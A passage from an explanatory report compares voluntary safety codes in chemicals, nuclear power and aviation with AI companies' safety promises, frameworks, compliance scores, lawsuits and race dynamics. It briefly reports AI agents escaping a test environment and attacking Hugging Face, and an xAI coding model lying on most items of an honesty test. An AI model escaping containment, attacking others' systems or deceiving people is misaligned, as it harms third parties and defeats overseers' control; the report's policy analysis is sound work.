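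King and Lenox suggested that sanctions would work only if "informed outsiders" administered them, and hoped that outside checks would let Responsible Care achieve its promise. From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. If a lack of outside checks had been the main problem, members should then have started to improve faster than non-members.

Third-party certification did not measurably reduce pollution or accidents in two studies. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents among 1,136 plants over the same years. Neither study rules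 out an effect, especially on accidents, which are rare. But the results suggest that audits have limits. An auditor who checks whether a company has a plan for reducing waste can approve the plan even if the waste doesn't go down. The emissions result is what one would expect if the cost of cutting pollution kept plants from doing it.

### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a cooling fault at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania led to a partial reactor meltdown. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent after the accident, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj writes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to police its own standards as well. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded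 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The fullest account of how INPO works comes from another disaster inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At that time 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and at least another week writing their report. They watched how staff handled simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant learned from mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to treat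 safety as box-ticking.

INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. INPO then congratulated the plants with a 1 at a larger dinner, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

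The grades also affected insurance premiums. Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly and which charges well-rated sites less. No owner had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover, so it could not escape a penalty simply by resigning. But the policies cover damage to the plant and the cost of interrupted power, so premiums reflect the owner's losses better than its neighbours'.

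INPO has no legal power over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, holds that power. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of how the two could work together. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond well enough, so INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

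Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO was willing to hurt a member. It also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, since more than two years of INPO's own inspections and letters had not been enough.

### The nuclear safety record

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, gave the oil spill inquiry. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced in a year, and by 2010 about 91 per cent. By then, automatic shutdowns, which a reactor's safety systems trigger when something goes wrong, had fallen from about seven a year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

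These figures don't isolate INPO's effect, because every operator belonged to it. The NRC, the insurers and the workplace safety agency were inspecting the same plants. Operators were also gaining experience, and they had a strong commercial reason to improve, because a reactor running at 91 per cent sells 44 per cent more electricity than one running at 63 per cent. Figures from the 1980s and 2010 can't show whether progress began when INPO did.

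They also leave out meltdowns, the danger that worries the public most. Suppose each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 3,000 chance of a meltdown every year. On average there would be one meltdown in 30 years, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance of none. Three decades without another accident like Three Mile Island are therefore weak evidence that the risk of one had fallen. Fewer automatic shutdowns and better-trained staff probably reduce that risk, but by an unknown amount.

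The nuclear figures fit the explanation that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran gave for chemicals. The large improvements were in measures that affect the owner's profits, because an unplanned shutdown costs a company money even if nobody is in danger. INPO therefore had an easier task than an association that asks its members to cut air pollution for their neighbours' benefit.

Even so, INPO's methods were much tougher than those of Responsible Care, and they probably made some difference. Inspectors who knew the work visited every plant, and chief executives could lose money and even their jobs over the results. The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped the industry improve. That seems right, though nobody can measure how much it helped.

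### Ratings that the public cannot see

INPO shows a site's grade to the companies' chief executives and site managers and lets the insurer see it, but people who live near the plant never learn it. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff will admit more to a visitor who won't publish what they say, and that a chief executive will accept a harsh grade more readily if it isn't published. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict.

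*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no evidence that the nuclear regulator, the NRC, was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. In about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff also dropped a planned safety notice because INPO had already told the industry about the problem. One case concerned relief valves that workers had set incorrectly at three plants. The NRC's notices were public and INPO's were not, so the public might not learn of a danger that every plant operator had been told about. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent its own. It acknowledged that much of the basic information was public anyway, because operators had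 to report incidents to the NRC.

Two years later, the campaign group Public Citizen went further and compared 56 of INPO's confidential reports with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that INPO had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reported the group's charge that the NRC was shielding the industry's self-evaluations from scrutiny. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic, has objected that INPO depends on money from the companies it inspects.

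Public Citizen's comparison can also be read in INPO's favour, since INPO's inspectors had found the problems and written them down. If the group was right, the regulator, the NRC, was at fault. Its inspectors could read INPO's reports, and from 1990 they were required to. Keeping reports from the public is less dangerous if a regulator sees everything and acts on it, but the public then has to trust the regulator without being able to check.

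### What aviation adds

Airlines, like nuclear operators, suffer when the public loses confidence in any one of them. Passengers share the danger, so an airline that frightens them loses business. In the 1950s only 20 per cent of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were only 4 or 5, the oil spill commission reported, although airlines were making at least ten times as many flights. The accident rate per flight had therefore fallen by more than 95 per cent. Better aircraft and government rules contributed too, and the totals don't show how much of the fall was due to voluntary programmes.

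Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons for AI from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. They argue that industry groups were key to improving safety in both industries, and that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise and money to address new risks. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies had recently formed, and two are for national regulators. Their evidence includes incident statistics and case histories, which can show that voluntary measures coincided with better safety but not what would have happened without them.

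Voluntary reporting of mistakes may be harder to establish in AI than in aviation. Aviation staff can report safety problems voluntarily to a confidential database, and the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a similar one for AI. Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also pool safety data and discuss them in regular joint forums, as the FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* describes. An airline reveals little by admitting that a pilot misread an instrument, and the report may help its competitors avoid a crash that would have hurt the whole industry. An AI company's report of a failure could reveal more about how its product works, so the company would have stronger reasons not to report it.

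Aviation also shows the risk of sharing the regulator's work with the industry. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf because they know the aircraft best. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this as a good way to share experts. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing employees had done much of the work of certifying the aircraft for the FAA.

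### When codes work, and how far AI companies meet the conditions

Chemical companies and nuclear operators both had a shared reputation to protect, but only the nuclear industry built a strong system of inspection. The risk of shared losses can therefore explain why firms write a code, but it doesn't ensure that the code works. Inspection alone was not enough either, if the studies of certification in chemicals are right. INPO combined expert inspection with penalties that a company could not avoid by leaving, and a regulator that could close a plant backed it. There are too few cases to tell which of these mattered most, or whether a code could work without one of them.

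Voluntary codes seem to have worked poorly in some industries that lacked a strong regulator. Electric utilities, which also founded INPO, persuaded the government to let them manage toxic coal ash under their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let big investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it four years later, during the financial crisis. The oil industry's safety standards came from its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, whereas INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power. People in the oil industry told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a level nearly every operator could easily meet.

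AI companies share losses to some extent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, and Bhardwaj calls the leading companies hostages of one another. But they also compete for the same customers, so one company may benefit from another's accident. King and Lenox noted that regulation had limited competition between nuclear operators. A utility could shut down a reactor for repairs without fearing that its rivals would use the time to build a better one. Every American nuclear operator also belonged to INPO, whereas only six companies signed the White House accord.

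Inspection would be harder too. Reactors stay in one place and come in a small number of designs. Oil executives told the commission that their technology changed too often to copy INPO fully, and officials worried that inspectors would see trade secrets. Both objections apply at least as strongly to AI. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to hire auditors, but Responsible Care's record raises the question of whether those auditors will judge how safe the systems are or only whether the company followed its own procedures. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing the companies that run AI models for customers, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Several of the technical checks it considers are of little use unless someone outsiders trust vouches for the result. It accepts that an industry group with accredited laboratories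 or independent auditors could do better.

Insurance could in principle provide the penalty, as it does for nuclear plants. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the leading AI developers, to cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A jointly owned insurer would have good reason to inspect its owners, since they would all pay for one member's disaster. He does not expect the companies to create one voluntarily, and recommends that governments require such insurance and bar individual companies from self-insuring instead.

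AI companies are furthest from meeting the last condition, a regulator that can step in. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who look to nuclear power as a model for domestic AI regulation are fairly optimistic. But much of what they want to borrow is law, such as liability rules and a duty on developers to show that risks stay below a set limit. An American utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor, so it has to take INPO's criticism seriously. An American AI company needs no such licence to release a model, and the industry's planned standards body would work without government oversight. If its inspectors found an AI company with problems like Peach Bottom's, no federal agency would have the power to shut it down.

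## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

The September 2026 accord is too recent to judge, but AI companies have been signing similar promises since 2023, and researchers have compared some of these with what the companies later published. By that measure, the leading developers have kept most of their 2023 promises, while the other signatories have kept fewer than half on average. The comparison doesn't cover what companies do in private, and several companies have since rewritten their most demanding promises.

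### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities and flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They also promised to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The other commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

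The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the text was at least written with a law in mind. But it covered only models more powerful than existing ones, so a company could sign without changing anything it already sold. The White House also didn't assign anyone to check whether the companies complied.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made stronger promises, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would respond. It also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Keeping that promise could cost a company much more than anything in the 2023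 list, because it might have to abandon an expensive model while competitors sold theirs.

The companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks setting all this out, but by November 2025 eight of the 20 had not, including all three Chinese signatories. This is the clearest broken promise on record, because there is little room to dispute whether a company has published a framework.

### The parts of a safety framework

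A framework is a set of conditional promises, each with four parts. The capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. A test shows whether the model has that ability. The safeguard is the protection the company must have in place if it does, and the consequence is what the company will do if the safeguard isn't ready.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could substantially help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. To test a model, biologists try to get that help from a version with its protections removed. If they succeed, the company must add filters that block such requests and strengthen its security against theft of the weights before releasing the model.

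One weak part can make a promise like this ineffective. If the threshold is vague, the company can deny that the model has reached it. A test that isn't rigorous can miss an ability the model has. If the company promises only that managers will "consider" a delay, it can release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The most careful check of the White House commitments is a peer-reviewed study by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find faults in its AI systems. They looked for the answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled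 the rest.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41.

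This is the opposite of what King and Lenox found in the chemical industry, where association members did worse than outsiders. But it doesn't show that the Forum made its members safer. Its members include the largest developers of advanced models, which already publish a great deal about their work and which the White House had in mind when it drafted the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the promises already suited their business.

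The companies scored best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92 per cent, though half of them made no models that generate either, and most of those got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still the highest figure for any commitment. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives this score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 in another, depending on whether Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no marks or full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. The second-lowest score was for paying outsiders to report faults, at 34 per cent.

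Some companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its reward programme for people who find security faults. The researchers gave it no credit because it had not said the programme covered its AI systems.

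### Did companies keep the promises that pay?

If companies mainly keep the promises that also help sales, those promises should have the best scores. Some results fit this well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since such reports are also advertising. Only five companies published safety evaluations, which they had promised under the same commitment on public reporting. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every type of risk on the White House's list.

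Other scores don't fit well with the idea that companies keep the promises that benefit them commercially. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models' weights, because a thief who copied them could take a company's most valuable product, yet the commitment to protect weights had the lowest score. Most companies that make AI-generated images labelled them, though doing so probably attracts few buyers.

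The low score for security may be due more to companies keeping their defences private than to neglecting them. The researchers acknowledge that describing defences in detail helps attackers, but they had to give companies that disclosed nothing the same score as companies that did nothing. Several of the low scorers also develop few models and have little to protect.

The data therefore can't show whether profit explains which promises companies kept. That would require knowing what each promise cost and what the companies would have done without it. A company that had always advertised its models' abilities got the same point as one that started a new programme because of its promise. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did differently.

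### Promises that are hard to break

A company can also keep its word by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores measured what the frameworks committed companies to do, not whether the companies did it. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

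AI companies are new to this kind of risk management, so they are bound to score low against a standard taken from nuclear power. It is fairer to compare them with what AI companies have shown to be possible. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

Many of the low marks stem from wording that is often as vague as the chemical industry's code. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would decide. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven gave their internal auditors no role.

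Companies can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research included the phrase "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)". The company replaced this with wording that contained no number, while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

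Companies often failed to mention that they had weakened a commitment. Zhu judged that when companies publicly explained their revisions, readers could not have identified 70 per cent of the weakened commitments from the explanations, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. OpenAI, for example, had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. Its next framework contained only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and its list of twelve changes did not mention that change.

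These percentages give trivial and serious edits equal weight, and the companies also added 173 new commitments. Zhu coded the changes largely with Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, and no second person coded them independently. The overall trend toward weaker commitments is still convincing, since nine of the twelve revisions weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened and Zhu published the passages for others to check. Such revisions also mean that a company can look compliant under its current framework after dropping a promise it would have broken.

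### Three disputed breaches

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believes companies evaded or ignored their own frameworks. The evidence is strongest against xAI. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

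Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

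The facts are less certain in Google's case. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The watchdog suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, but it has not proved this.

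In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own rule required. ASME could have sent the question about Hydrolevel's device to an engineer with no stake in the answer. No independent body can settle a dispute over an AI company's framework before the company releases the model.

### The July 2026 grades

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, including testing and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

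| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

No company scored above a D+ for its preparations against AI escaping human control. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development.

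The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also improves a company's chances of a good grade, because it gives the reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered in earlier years but not this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Other factors also affected its grade, including reports that people had used its chatbot to create sexual images of children. The institute concedes that it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful.

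The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. One indicator in its index records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the graders have prominently warned about AI. It also included Mistral's reply that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, and that those customers can build in the safety controls they need.

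These objections weaken the letter grades more than the ranking. Other researchers, using different questions, also ranked Anthropic's framework highest and ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google highest on the 2023 commitments. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute borrowed its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, the group behind Stelling's study, and all the researchers relied mainly on public documents, so the rankings may partly reflect which companies write the most about safety.

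### What a broken promise costs

The first penalty for breaking a promise is supposed to be a loss of reputation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that a company that breaks a public promise risks public anger and government action if people are paying attention. People often aren't. After employee protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and world politics. Wildeford thinks companies generally suffer little for such reversals. The four companies criticised over their pause promises still took the top four places in the July index.

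Negligence law offers a slower remedy, because someone has to suffer harm first and then prove who caused it. Courts often decide whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If most AI developers adopt a precaution, someone harmed by a developer that skipped it could cite the common practice as evidence of carelessness, even if that developer had never promised anything. A widely followed code is therefore more useful to the public than its voluntary status suggests.

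Consumer-protection law is more direct, because a false assurance can be illegal in itself. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to treat OpenAI's conduct as an unfair and deceptive trade practice (*In re OpenAI*, 2024). State governments have since gone to court. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's consumer law in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was.

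On 16 November 2026, California filed the lawsuit that comes closest to enforcing a safety promise. That July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents were escaping, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

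California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

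Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had brought a more ambitious case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. It relies on the same state law, Section 17200 of California's business code, which prohibits unfair business practices as well as fraudulent ones. The groups argue that no industry has the right "to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products" (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

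The groups in this case argue that building such systems is unlawful even if the companies have broken no promise, because it endangers public health and interferes with other people's computers, which makes it a public nuisance. They quote the companies' leaders to show that the companies know the danger. They also have to explain why they are entitled to sue, and Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported their argument that they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

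Asking a judge to freeze the most advanced work of five companies is a much bigger request than asking the judge to hold one company to its assurances, and probably a harder one to win. Both suits could also lead companies to promise less, to avoid being accused of deception, and to say less about the dangers, to give opponents fewer admissions to quote. That would be a loss, since much of what outsiders know about these risks comes from the companies.

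### Which promises are now law

The promise to publish a safety framework and follow it has gained the most legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to do both. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

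The European Union reached a similar result in a different way. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic (large-scale) risks. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and review it at least once a year. They must also send the office any update within five business days and explain what changed and why.

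These laws make it riskier to ignore a framework, but California's SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its framework says. A promise to halt development is therefore enforceable under SB 53 only if the company puts it in the framework it publishes to comply with the law. The fine is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. At that ratio, the maximum for one violation is equivalent to about 14 cents for someone with $100,000.

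A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write easier ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner and says it has risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. A reasonable case for having two documents is that a company may be willing to set itself ambitious goals only if it won't be fined for missing them. But an auditor who checks Anthropic's compliance with the law will be using the weaker document.

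Legislators can avoid this problem by writing the duty into the law itself, so that a developer can't escape it by leaving it out of its framework. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add such a duty to SB 53. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other people's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

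## What happens to an AI safety framework when rivals do not follow it?

Some AI companies promise to stop training or releasing a model they can't yet make safe, but this promise is hard to keep while competitors carry on. Since 2025, some have added a competitor-contingent clause, which lets a company relax its promise if rivals don't keep a similar one. Such clauses might stop the least careful company from taking over the field, or they might give every company an excuse to relax its promise.

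### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster leaves every team with nothing.

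A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en).

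If µ and e are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams settle on 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If two teams are half as hostile, the formula gives complete safety.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts 90 per cent. Averaged over all possible leads, two such teams face a 67 per cent risk, compared with 50 per cent when they don't know each other's capabilities. This result applies only to openness about capabilities. The model doesn't consider what would happen if teams could check one another's precautions and respond to them.

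It also assumes a single finish line and one winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made less extreme assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies will underinvest in safety whenever coming first is worth enough more than coming second, even if the race never ends. They acknowledged that coming first might not bring such an advantage in AI, since latecomers in many industries do better by learning from the pioneer.

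They also asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies pay for their failures. If so, a dangerous race is not inevitable in AI either, but AI companies currently pay for less of the harm they might cause.

Competitors can change a company's release plans. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. Fortune (2025) reported this in an article about Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI and considered the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble. Releasing a model earlier leaves less time to test it, though it doesn't necessarily mean less testing.

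### Two companies that would both prefer to be careful

A small example shows why good intentions may not be enough to keep companies careful. Two companies compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the prize evenly. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A disaster would leave both with nothing, and its probability is 5 per cent if both are careful, 15 per cent if one rushes and 20 per cent if both rush.

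If both are careful, each expects 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 47.5, B gets 47.5 | A gets 17, B gets 68 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 68, B gets 17 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Company A gets a higher payoff by rushing, whether B is careful (68 instead of 47.5) or rushes too (40 instead of 17). The same is true for B, so both rush. Each then gets 40 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were careful, and a disaster is four times as likely. These payoffs leave out harm to bystanders, so the public may lose far more than the companies do.

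Now suppose that each company can immediately see whether the other is careful, and will rush if the other does. Neither company can then be the only one to rush. Each gets a payoff of 47.5 if both stay careful and 40 if both rush, so both stay careful. The threat to rush is believable because rushing is the better response to a rival that has started to rush.

To deter rushing, inspectors would have to catch nearly three cheats in four. A company with a probability p of rushing unnoticed expects 68p + 40(1 − p), which is more than 47.5 if p is above about 0.27.

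These numbers also illustrate four of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues thought would help companies cooperate. Cooperation is easier if a careful company loses less when a rival exploits it (the 17), if the rival gains less by doing so (the 68), if companies gain more when they are all careful (the 47.5), or if everyone is worse off when they all race (the 40). The fifth condition is trust, which matters most where checking is weak.

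### A third company that does not join

A third company that always rushes can undo the arrangement. Suppose it takes 70 of the 100 when the other two are careful, leaving them 15 each, and that all three get a third of the prize if everyone rushes. The risk of disaster is still 15 per cent if one company rushes, but rises to 25 per cent if all three do. The two members expect 0.85 × 15 = 12.75 each if they stay careful and 0.75 × 33.3 = 25 each if they both rush, so they may agree to give up their precautions even if they trust each other completely.

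Whether members can ignore an outsider depends on how far behind it is. If it is so far behind that rushing wins it only 10 against careful members and 4 against rushing ones, the members expect 0.85 × 45 = 38.25 from care and 0.75 × 48 = 36 from rushing, so they do better to stay careful. An arrangement among AI companies therefore has to include the developers near the front, but not every developer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. On those figures, an American company can't ignore its American rivals, and whether it can ignore the Chinese ones depends on how long it wants to wait.

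### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

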